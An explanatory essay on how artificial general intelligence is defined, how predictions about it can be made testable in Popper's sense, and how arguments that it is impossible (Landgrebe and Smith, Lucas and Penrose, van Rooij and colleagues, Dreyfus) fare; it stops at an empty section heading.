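# Will general artificial intelligence ever be achieved, and how can a skeptic's prediction about it be tested?

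## What is being predicted, and when a prediction can be proved wrong

Artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI) is an AI system whose competence is about as broad as a human's. Unlike a chess program, which only plays chess, it would handle most of the mental work that people do, including work its makers never prepared it for. Researchers have disagreed about how broad, how good and how reliable such a system must be for as long as the term has existed. Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper, for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. This history comes from *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind. Legg co-founded the company and co-wrote the paper.

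The meaning of "AGI" has shifted since executives and investors took up the term. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), Musser writes that the field reached general AI several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Most of the leading systems are built on large language models, which are neural networks whose basic training task is to predict the next word of a text. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a vast set of numbers adjusted during training, rather than from rules someone wrote. Many of these models also handle images and other data. Predicting the next word well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, and the models can do things nobody directly trained them to do.

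### Three kinds of definition

One family of definitions measures intelligence by the range of situations in which a system succeeds. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected what psychologists and AI researchers had written about intelligence and summarized it in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed this mathematically as a repeated exchange in which the agent sends an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Almost any game, test or job can be described this way. In their simplest example, two coins are tossed each round, and the player guesses how many will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. Always guessing one is the best policy if the coins are fair, but it may not be if they are biased, and an intelligent player would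 notice this after some rounds and change its guess.

The score of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate (with total reward kept finite), V is the reward the agent can expect to collect there, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Simple environments count for most, since each extra bit halves the weight. The formula gives a scale that runs from the simplest reactive device to a theoretically perfect agent, with no mark on it where "general" begins. Nor can anyone run the test as written: *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as purely theoretical and unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

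Economic definitions start from work instead. The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines general AI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Statisticians already count work and its value, but the definition leaves open whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages, and whether the humans are average workers or good ones. OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2023 to treat general AI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, according to documents reported by The Information and cited in Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*. The same essay objects that economic value is a relation between a thing and the people who want it, so it changes with demand even when the thing itself does not. Under such a definition, a system could start or stop counting as general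 AI without any change in what it can do.

The third approach compares machines with human minds, ability by ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines a general AI as one that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from a standard psychological model of human cognition, weighted each at 10%, and adapted the tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%. GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that the score measures human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, and does not directly predict automation.

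Even this approach involves choices that are easy to miss. Burnell and colleagues also list ten faculties, but not the same ten. They include the production of movements, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills. Burnell and colleagues compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, which is a lower bar than "well-educated" suggests. Other researchers reject the comparison with humans altogether. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from a Cambridge research centre, summarises a *Science* article in which they propose asking instead whether a system's profile suits a particular role, whether working with it strengthens people, and how its use affects society at large.

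GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how far the verdicts can diverge. The evidence on it consists largely of benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The one closest in spirit to Legg and Hutter is ARC-AGI-3, which drops a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and leaves it to work out the goal. In AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), a review of the public evidence, Astra's score is 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around a model that gives it prompts, tools and memory while it works; the second one preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. Someone who accepted these environments as a fair sample,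 and the better harness as part of the system, could call Astra general on the first definition. (ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, warns against that inference.)

Nobody has shown that the same system meets the charter's definition. OpenAI itself reports a score of 41.4% on a test called AutomationBench, and Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, judged the day after the launch that the public evidence did not establish that the system outperformed humans at most economically valuable work. For the ability-by-ability comparison, AGI Society notes that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several of the dimensions researchers have proposed.

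Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, ran the same exercise more systematically. He used five families of definition, and evidence from 2024 and 2025, to test the claim that current systems are general because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under the family that counts task performance. It did not hold under three others, and it could not be judged under the economic family without data on machines replacing labour. He chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so the details still need an independent check, but it is hard to dispute that the definitions give different results, since they measure different things.

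### Four claims that people run together

Skeptics about general AI may be making any of several claims. Some say it is impossible for a machine of any design. Others say that present methods, which in 2026 are mainly large language models, will not achieve it, though other methods might. Some say only that it will not arrive by a given date, and others dispute only the claim that it already exists.

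The first position implies the other three, but none of them implies the first. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers Musser interviewed, argues that today's machines don't qualify because a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the whole Internet. But he also describes a system he would accept, one that is more compact than people, has read less and learns better, so he does not believe general AI is impossible. Similarly, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that high benchmark scores fall short of the flexible, reliable competence that the term once meant. Someone could accept their whole argument and still expect general AI within ten years.

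The result of testing one claim only sometimes tells us about another. If a general AI appears in 2030, those who called it impossible are wrong, and so are those who said "not before 2035". If none appears by the end of 2027, a skeptic who predicted this is right, but we learn almost nothing about whether general AI is possible.

### What one case can settle, and what waiting can settle

The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would count against it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* illustrates this with two stock examples. Finding one unicorn would confirm "Unicorns exist", but no failed search can refute it, because there is always somewhere else to look. A single black swan would refute "All swans are white", though even a thousand white swans would not prove it.

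"General AI will exist some day" is like the claim that unicorns exist. One case would confirm it, but failure to find one can't refute it, because the claim sets no deadline. "No machine will ever do X" is like the claim that all swans are white, since a single counterexample would refute it but no number of failed machines can prove it. Popper did not think untestable statements were meaningless, and some become testable later. Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy at first yielded no prediction that could fail, but later astronomers found ways to test it. As the two claims about machines are worded, only the skeptic could lose a bet on either.

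Setting a date removes the asymmetry. On 1 January 2031, both the prediction "A machine will do X by 31 December 2030" and its denial can be judged true or false.

| Claim | What would refute it | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| General AI is impossible | One general AI | No observation; at most an argument |
| Present methods will not reach it | One general AI built by those methods | No observation, however long the wait |
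| It will not arrive by a stated date | One general AI by that date | The date passing without one |
| It is already here | Every existing system failing the agreed test | One existing system passing it |

A dated prediction such as "no machine did X before 2031" is hard to confirm even after the date has passed, because a laboratory might have an unreleased system that did it. Popper accepted "there is a raven in this place at this time" as a plain report on which a test can rest, but not "there are no ravens in this place at this time", since it describes no individual thing that anyone could observe. The dated prediction is a statement of the second kind. The problem is a practical one, since OpenAI attributed its proposed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, to an internal model more capable than Astra. A predictor can avoid this problem by counting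 only what someone has publicly demonstrated by the date.

Critics of Popper have pointed out that a failed prediction never refutes a theory by itself, because the fault may lie in the instruments or in a background assumption. Popper accepted this and distinguished between saving a theory in a way that makes a new, testable prediction and saving it in a way that doesn't. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that there was an unseen planet, which gave them a new prediction that could have failed. They calculated where the planet must be and found Neptune. Marxists, in Popper's telling, explained away the survival of capitalism without predicting anything new.

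Both sides of the dispute over general AI can explain away a test result that goes against them. When a machine passes, the skeptic can blame contamination, meaning that the questions or answers were in the model's training data. This objection is fair if the skeptic also predicts that the machine will fail fresh questions of the same kind, and then tests that prediction. When a machine fails, the believer can blame the harness. Astra's two scores show that this excuse is sometimes correct, but the believer still has to provide a better harness and run the test again. Redefining the target is easier than either excuse. Musser recalls that the field used to move the boundary after every advance, such as the victories at chess and Go, so that machines never crossed it, and that the leading companies have lately been trying to erase it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues complain that erasing the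 boundary has weakened the term.

### What a predictor has to fix

Setting a deadline does not make a prediction about "general AI" testable if the term is left undefined. Two people could agree on every fact about a system on the last day of 2030 and still disagree about whose prediction was right. To prevent this, they can write down in advance the conditions that will decide the outcome, usually called resolution terms, which involve at least six choices.

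Whether a model counts as general AI depends largely on which tasks the definition includes. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick defined general AI as "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" done on a computer, and rated the model Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" there. He added that if the term meant consistently running a business unaided, the model was probably not there yet. His trials were informal, and he stopped the business experiment before it could fail or succeed, but his verdict on the same model changed with the task. Including physical tasks can also change the verdict. When Elon Musk announced in November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived, the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that there was still no car able to drive itself in all conditions, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on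 AI* (2026).

Some skeptics distrust any list of tasks as a test of general intelligence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that quite different processes can produce the same output. Their example is pigeons that psychologists trained to pick out photographs with people in them. The birds succeeded on new photographs too, but that does not show that they could reason flexibly. Burnell and colleagues instead count what a system accomplishes, however it does so. A skeptic who cares about the process can still make a testable prediction by naming a failure that the wrong process should cause. One candidate, from Quattrociocchi and colleagues, is overconfidence. When people were asked to judge the reliability of news sources on thin evidence, they often held back, while language models tended to answer confidently even when the uncertainty was marked in the input.

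The predictor must also say whether the system is one model or several, which harness it uses, and whether successes by different models can be combined. The date should be more precise than it usually is. For example, Inc. Russia reported in late 2026 that Legg had raised his probability of general AI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, but "by 2028" can mean by the first day of that year or by the last.

Resources include time, money, tools and human help. Legg and Hutter give an example in which changing only the number of rounds reverses which agent scores higher. One agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round. Another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2, then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads 90 to 36, but after 1,000 it trails 900 to 936. Human help is harder to count. A model Mollick used built a literature course that he thought would have taken people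 months, but the first version was dull, and the model did not identify the problem until he pointed it out. Whether that counts as a success depends on how many such corrections the prediction's terms allow.

Stakes matter because most forecasts are probabilities. Neither outcome would refute Legg's 65% forecast, because he left a 35% chance that general AI would fail to appear. With a stake at agreed odds, a forecaster who is badly wrong loses something even if no single event proves the error.

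Someone then has to decide the outcome. Popper conceded that people can always question the observation meant to settle a test, so testing stops only when those involved agree to accept some report. He doubted that a claim was empirical if they could not agree on what would count against it. Two bettors who expect to disagree can name a judge beforehand. Aguilera Briones would also ask who wrote the criterion, who may revise it, and who gains from each verdict. He allows that a company that profits from declaring general AI may be right to declare it, but its interest counts against using its criterion as a public standard.

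## Whether general AI is possible in principle

Failed attempts to build general AI can't prove that it is impossible, no matter how many there are, so people who believe it is impossible need an argument. Most of the well-known ones are mathematical. They are easier to judge alongside the argument that general AI is possible, which is fairly simple.

### Why brains suggest that it can be done

People have general intelligence, and people are physical objects. The philosopher David Chalmers built two arguments on this in *The Singularity* (2010). In the first, he argues that the brain is a machine, in the broad sense that its parts interact according to physical laws, and that people will one day be able to emulate it by running a close simulation of its workings on other hardware. An emulation would behave much as the brain does, so it would have human-level intelligence. Chalmers concludes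 that human-level AI will arrive unless something stops people from building it, such as a catastrophe, a ban or a loss of interest.

The doubtful step is the emulation, though it doesn't require a copy of every particle. Chalmers had in mind a simulation of neurons, or of something smaller if neurons turn out to be too coarse, and the simulation could get details wrong. Alan Turing made a similar point about precision in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Some people thought a digital computer couldn't imitate the brain because nerves work with continuous quantities. Turing compared the brain to a differential analyser, an analogue calculating machine whose answers vary slightly. A digital computer can't predict exactly what the analyser will give for π, but if it picks at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, in suitable proportions, a questioner will have trouble telling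 the two apart.

Chalmers's second argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight or understanding, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that any creatures able to ask how hard it is for intelligence to evolve will find that it evolved on their own planet, however rarely it evolves elsewhere. We can therefore infer little about the difficulty from our own existence. This weakens conclusions about how much effort general AI will take and when it will arrive, but one case is still enough to show that some arrangement of matter is generally intelligent.

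An opponent can answer that the brain does something no machine could do, or that people have no way to build a machine that does what the brain does. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose gave the first answer. The more recent arguments are mostly of the second kind.

### Systems that mathematics cannot model

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, agree that the brain is physical and describe their position as a version of strict materialism. They say that nobody can obtain the equations for a brain's behaviour. They do not say that the behaviour would be uncomputable if someone had those equations.

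Their first premise is that computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models, so a computer can't reproduce a process that has no adequate model, however fast the computer is. The second is that human intelligence comes from a complex system, by which they mean one that evolves, stays out of equilibrium, responds to context and has no stable space of possible states. The third is that mathematics can model such systems only partly, approximately and for limited purposes. They conclude that no program can reproduce human intelligence.

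Much of the weight rests on the idea of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one history for long enough gives the same average as taking all possible histories together. Write T for the rule that moves a system forward one step, x for its starting state and f for whatever we are measuring. Then, for almost every starting state,

lim (n→∞) (1/n) Σ f(Tᵏx) = E[f], with k running from 0 to n − 1

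The left side is the average along one history, and E[f] is the average over all states, weighted by their probability. George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that the two averages are equal whenever the system doesn't split into separate regions that its histories never leave. Landgrebe and Smith's example is an idealised bottle of water at rest, in which every molecule is equally likely to be anywhere over time, as long as the bottle isn't heated or shaken.

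They take an example of the opposite kind from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so mean wealth across all players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins one round and loses the next has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original stake, so the typical player loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with £100, the mean after 20 rounds is about £265, while a player with ten wins and ten losses has about £35. Only a quarter of players finish ahead. The mean is high because a few players win enormous amounts. Someone who wins all 20 rounds, which has about a one in a million chance of happening, ends with more than £332,000.

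The argument applies to AI because of how programs learn from examples. Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error on the training data. That average is a good estimate of the error in later use only if the later data come from the same fixed distribution, meaning that the same kinds of cases appear with the same frequencies. Landgrebe and Smith hold that people and their surroundings never produce such a distribution, because new situations keep appearing that the training data did not represent. In their view, good results in training and testing therefore do not guarantee good results after deployment.

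This problem is real and familiar to engineers, but non-ergodicity is not quite its cause. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, yet the last-but-one paragraph gives a complete mathematical model of it. Or take a bag holding two coins, one of which lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Someone draws a coin and tosses it for ever. The long-run share of heads is 90% or 10%, never the 50% average over both coins, so the process is non-ergodic. A learner would still know which coin it was after a few tosses and predict well from then on. Landgrebe and Smith themselves warn that the gamble does not generalise to real complex systems. Their conclusion depends on the further claim that human situations change in ways no learner could follow, which the mathematics of ergodicity does not establish.

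Having no guarantee of success is also different from being certain to fail. In their earlier paper *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Landgrebe and Smith class both the brain and the global climate system as processes that elude mathematical modelling. Yet weather forecasters work with partial models of the climate system, and airlines and farmers plan by their forecasts, even though these fail beyond a couple of weeks. If general AI means competence about as broad as a person's, a partial model of the brain might be enough. Landgrebe and Smith disagree because they think intelligence needs the entire system in working order, and they point out that even intoxication impairs it. But a slightly drunk person can still hold a conversation, cook and find the way home, which suggests that intelligence can tolerate some disruption to the brain.

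A harder objection is that people learn too. A child learns from a limited past in the same changing world and copes with situations it has never met. Landgrebe and Smith accept this, and even define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to such situations without preparation. So they have to claim that no learner people could build can cope with the changing world, even though some physical learners can. Their only support for this claim is their first premise, that people need a mathematical model of whatever they build.

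That premise goes back at least to 1843, when Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do only what "we know how to order it to perform". Landgrebe and Smith read her as saying that a machine will have no counterpart of human intentions until we can tell it how to have them, which would require a mathematical description of intentions. Turing answered Lovelace by proposing to build something like a child's mind and educate it. He expected that the machine's teacher would often have very little idea of what was going on inside it. Companies now make language models in roughly this way. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that networks can develop models that no person designed, but they think any such model stays tied to its training data.

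Some philosophers would support skeptics more on whether thought can be explained than on whether it can be built. *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism* (Herzog, Doerig and Sachse, 2023) argues that under certain conditions complexity could make it impossible, even in principle, to explain a higher-level function in terms of its physical parts, even though everything is physical. If this is right, neuroscience may never explain thought neuron by neuron. But people can produce things without being able to explain them, as farmers did when they bred cattle for thousands of years before anyone could explain heredity.

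Landgrebe and Smith make a stronger case against two common theoretical arguments for general AI. The first appeals to the universal approximation theorem, proved in 1989. According to the theorem, a neural network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs as closely as we like, provided the layer is large enough. So if intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to responses, the argument goes, some network can produce it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem proves only that suitable settings exist, and gives no reason to think that training will find them. It also applies to a fixed function on a bounded range of inputs, conditions that real life does not meet.

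The first part of this reply is clearly correct. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) recounts a theorem that Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest published in 1992 about a network with only two hidden units and one output unit. They proved that deciding whether any settings of this network fit a given set of examples is NP-complete. Nobody has found a method that solves an NP-complete problem quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The theorem is about the worst case, so most practical cases could still be easy.

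The other argument rests on a principle that the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985, now known as the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. Church and Turing had argued in 1936 that a simple kind of abstract machine can carry out any calculation a person could do by following rules. Deutsch went further and claimed that a universal quantum computer can simulate any finite physical system. The brain is such a system, so if the principle is true, a computer could simulate a brain.

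Landgrebe and Smith reply, correctly, that the principle is a conjecture. They add that under it we could simulate a brain if we had its equations and its starting state, which would include some 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings with which they exchange energy. Nobody could measure all of that. This seems right as a reply to Deutsch, but Chalmers's argument does not depend on particles, and a neuron-level emulation would need far fewer measurements. To answer Chalmers, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no description coarser than the particle level preserves the brain's intelligence.

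Finally, they say that even a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. It's true that it would not predict such an environment, but neither does the brain it copies, and a simulated person who forecast no better than real people do would still be generally intelligent.

### What Gödel's theorem does and does not show

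Lucas and Penrose thought they had found an ability that people have and machines must lack. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel studied formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a machine could apply. For any such system F that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, he showed how to construct a statement, usually written G(F), which amounts to "F does not prove this statement". If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then it can't prove G(F), so G(F) is true.

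Lucas drew his conclusion in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961). Suppose a machine has all of a mathematician's ability. Everything it can prove follows from some formal system F. If F is consistent, the machine can't prove G(F). The mathematician, however, can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G(F) is true. So the mathematician can do something the machine can't, and the same argument applies to any other machine. Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994, and concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate. *Learning in brain and machine* states the result more cautiously, as a suggestion that the mind is not a formal logical system.

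The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already objected in 1960 that the mathematician can see only that G(F) is true if F is consistent, which the machine can prove too. To conclude that G(F) is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. That may be reasonable for a short list of familiar axioms, but if a system captured everything a human mathematician could ever prove, nobody could even read through its axioms, let alone vouch for them. Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that Gödel's theorem is compatible with our being machines, as long as we can't find out which machines we are.

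Mathematicians are not consistent. They make mistakes and notice some of them later. Lucas replied that a person's errors are lapses rather than a settled policy, but a machine can have lapses too. Turing said in a 1947 lecture that a machine we expect to be infallible cannot also be intelligent. One could in principle list everything a language model would ever assert about arithmetic, but the list would contain contradictions, so Gödel's theorem, which applies only to consistent systems, would not apply to it.

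C. H. Whiteley showed in 1962 how easily the argument can rule out people as well, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everybody except Lucas can see that it is true and say so without contradiction. This is a limit on Lucas, but it hardly shows that he lacks a mind. Turing had already pointed out in 1950 that although every particular machine has its limits, nobody had proved that the human intellect has none. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) goes further and claims a limit on comprehension that holds for any real-world entity, whether or not it reasons infallibly, and that people and machines would therefore share.

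General AI could still be possible even if a Gödel argument succeeded. The argument would show that a machine misses certain truths of arithmetic that a logician can recognise, but most well-educated adults have never recognised one either. Penrose's further conclusion, about physics, would rule out emulating a brain on an ordinary computer, but not building a different kind of device that used the same physical process as the brain.

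### Whether human-like behaviour can be learned from data

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, grant nearly everything that Lucas and Penrose deny. They accept for the sake of argument that thinking is a form of computation and that a program with human-like behaviour exists. They claim to have proved that finding it by learning from data would take an astronomical amount of time or data, so that nobody will do it in the next few decades.

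Their proof is about an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many perfect examples of human behaviour as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her program has to fit within some fixed amount of memory, and it must satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

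Here s is a situation, A(s) is what the program does in it, B is the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in that situation. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of blind guessing. If 2 behaviours out of 1,000 would be human-like, guessing succeeds 0.2% of the time. The program only has to beat that rate by ε(n), which can be small as long as it doesn't shrink too fast as n, the length of the situation's description, grows. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time she tries.

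The proof then connects her task to a puzzle that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be NP-hard, which means at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. The puzzle provides a source of examples, each a string of bits labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. Solving the puzzle means deciding which is true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for her task, she could run it several times on the puzzle's examples, as if they were human behaviour, and test the resulting programs on new examples. If the best program clearly beat chance, the first alternative would be true, and otherwise the second. Her method would then solve Hirahara's puzzle quickly, so she can't have one on the usual assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solution.

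The proof is mathematically valid, but it doesn't establish the headline claim. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that "distribution" first means the pattern of situations and responses found in human life, but in the proof it means any pattern that a computer can sample efficiently. Hirahara's examples need not resemble anything a person would do. The theorem therefore shows that no method can learn every such pattern, which researchers have known in outline since the 1980s. It leaves open whether some method can learn the human one.

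Guerzhoy illustrates his point most clearly by replacing human behaviour with photographs. The proof does not depend on the examples being human, so it would also show that no program could learn to label the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection that neural networks learned to classify in 2012. It would even show that no program could learn to tell bright images from dark ones. He compares the mistake to calling one particular logic puzzle hard because puzzles of that type are hard in the worst case.

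Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner can exploit. For example, chess players almost always make legal moves, and people rarely produce strings of random letters. A learner whose built-in assumptions suit this structure can succeed where a blind search would fail. The 2012 networks succeeded in this way because their design suited natural images. Nobody knows whether equally good assumptions exist for human behaviour as a whole, or how to find them if they do. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to know either, and says only that the impossibility is unproven.

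One way to repair the proof would be to find a part of human behaviour that is unlearnable. People can carry out algorithms, and some algorithms, such as those used in cryptography, produce output that nobody can predict from examples. Guerzhoy replies that people do such work with pen and paper, and that it may be learnable if the data include the intermediate steps. If the data leave them out, the task becomes artificial. No one can learn to predict messages a person has encoded with a secret random key, so a machine's failure to do so would not be evidence about its intelligence.

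Children again pose a problem for the argument, because they too become human-like partly by observing what others do, and the theorem covers every possible learning method. If the theorem applied to human behaviour as such, it would seem to make growing up intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that evolution has equipped children with the right assumptions, and I think most readers would accept that. But then the right assumptions make the task manageable, and the question becomes whether engineers can find them.

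Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, van Rooij and colleagues explicitly rule out approximation. They say that present systems fail to capture human behaviour "even approximately", and that anything built in the short run will be a decoy. They also rule out assembling a mind from separately built parts, because a fast way of combining the parts would amount to a fast way of building the whole.

### Know-how that nobody has written down

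The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked an earlier kind of AI, in which programmers tried to write knowledge down as facts and rules. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that most human skill doesn't take this form. A learner driver may change gear at a speed the instructor has named, but an experienced driver responds to the sound of the engine, the road and the traffic without consulting any rule. Adding more rules doesn't help, because each rule needs another to determine when it applies, and so on without end. People avoid this regress because they already have a sense of what matters, which they get from having bodies, needs and a shared way of life. If general intelligence requires this kind of know-how, and nobody can write it down, then nobody can program general intelligence.

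Turing had answered a simpler version of this argument in 1950. Some people reasoned that machines follow rules, but no set of rules tells a person what to do in every circumstance, so people are not machines. Turing thought this confused rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. A person can consciously follow a rule of conduct, such as "Stop if you see red lights", whereas a law of behaviour, such as "If you pinch him he will squeak", describes him whether he knows it or not. Even if no complete rulebook exists for human conduct, laws of behaviour may still govern human bodies, and a machine could conform to such laws without containing a rulebook.

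The history of AI has supported Dreyfus's claims about rules more than his claims about machines. Hand-written rules did turn out to be a poor way to produce everyday competence, but neural networks learn patterns from examples without anyone stating those patterns as rules. Dreyfus saw that his original argument did not apply to them, and he made a different one in the 1992 edition of his book. He wrote that a network can generalise from its examples in countless ways, and that it might require a body and needs like ours to generalise as people do.

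Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, discuss a related doubt, that intelligence may be a messy collection of task-specific tricks with no neat formal description. They reply that later research may find such a description, and that a machine's intelligence might have a different core from ours. The first reply is only a hope, but the second is stronger, because a skeptic who says that machines can't have human know-how hasn't shown that they can't reach the same results by other means.

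Landgrebe and Smith have revived Dreyfus's argument in a form that applies to machine learning. They say that practical intelligence operates below consciousness and underlies the rest of thought, and that no relevant training data for it could ever exist. This is plausible for text, because people don't write down how they keep their balance. But cameras and sensors record movement, and a robot can generate its own data by trial and error, which is also how people learn to balance. Unlike the other three arguments, Dreyfus's doesn't count against human learners, because it rests on something they have that the machines he criticized lacked. For the same reason, it leaves open whether a machine could succeed if it had a body and could practise. A machine that only follows rules could also be useful without matching human skill, just as a learner driver can drive, though badly, by following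 the instructor's rules.

### The failures these arguments predict

An argument that no machine could ever be generally intelligent should imply something that machines will keep failing to do. The Gödel argument is the hardest to test in this way. It implies that people will come to know, on good grounds, some mathematical truth that no machine can establish. Ordinary theorems can't test this, however impressive they are, because a machine can in principle find any formal proof by searching long enough. A machine's failure on a given statement wouldn't settle the matter either, because a better machine might succeed. Penrose's version also predicts that physicists will find a process at work in the brain that no computer can simulate. Experiments could bear on that claim, but physicists have found no such process so far.

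Van Rooij and colleagues are committed to the claim that, as situations grow more complicated, any AI that engineers produce by learning should fall towards the level of blind guessing at what a person might do. They expect careful testing to reveal this, and they cite systems that looked human-like on loose tests but did badly on stricter ones. Yet a system can differ from people in many ways and still do far better than chance, so showing differences is not enough. To test the claim, someone would have to take a fair sample of situations from human life, sort them by complexity and compare the machine's responses with the range of human ones. The theorem doesn't specify how complicated a situation must be before the decline begins, so a defender would have to name a level in advance. Otherwise, the defender could always say that the test was too easy. It would also help to drop van Rooij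 and colleagues' remark that anyone who finds an AI very human-like isn't testing it critically enough, because under that rule no success could count against their claim.

Dreyfus's later position suggests that machines without human-like bodies would generalise in the wrong way where people rely on unspoken skill. Landgrebe and Smith's position leads to a stricter prediction. If no training data for practical intelligence can exist, a robot should not be able to walk into a stranger's kitchen, find what it needs and make a meal without special preparation. A robot that did this reliably in many kitchens would refute their claim.

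The most definite prediction is in Landgrebe and Smith's 2019 paper. They reasoned that a general AI would have to be capable of human dialogue, because almost any useful work involves it. For example, a robot that moves goods has to understand warnings and instructions, and a program that processes insurance claims has to understand what people have written. They then argued that no mathematical model of human dialogue is possible, and concluded that there can be no general AI. They also gave a usable standard: the machine should converse on an open-ended variety of topics without the human having to make special efforts to accommodate it.

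They listed three obstacles that they called insurmountable. The first was that dialogue doesn't meet the conditions of any known type of mathematical model. For example, it lacks the Markov property, under which the next step depends only on the present state. But a model can treat the whole conversation so far as its present state, and language models do roughly this, up to a maximum length. The second was that dialogue varies as much as human culture does, so there could never be enough data. Children learn to converse from a small fraction of the words that a language model reads, which suggests that the amount of data isn't decisive. The third was that much of what people mean is implicit, and no record of their words contains all of it. This is the most serious of the three, though human listeners also have to infer what people mean from incomplete evidence.

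Landgrebe and Smith wrote when Siri and Alexa were typical of what machines could do in conversation, and they expected machines to manage dialogue only in highly restricted contexts. That expectation has failed, since chatbots now converse on nearly any subject, and judges in some controlled tests have taken them for people. It is less clear whether the stricter claim has also failed, because users still make special efforts that the standard forbids. They rephrase questions to suit the machine, repeat things it has lost track of and check its answers for invented facts. One could count these efforts and compare the number with the repairs people make when they talk to each other. A machine that needed no more of them than a human partner does, over long conversations on topics it didn't choose, would disprove the premise of the 2019 argument.

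In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith added a broader prediction. They propose tests built from constantly renewed material that developers have kept out of training and can't tune their systems to. They expect machines to fail these tests because, in their view, machines can't handle sequences of words or symbols that were absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false, since most long sentences that people type into a chatbot have never appeared before and the chatbot usually handles them. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean material that differs from the training data in some deeper way. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 are evidence against some versions of that claim, although Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a set of small games with a common format is still a narrow and stable world. They would need to specify beforehand how different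 the material must be and how well a person with no preparation does on it.

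## Whether present methods will get there, or already have

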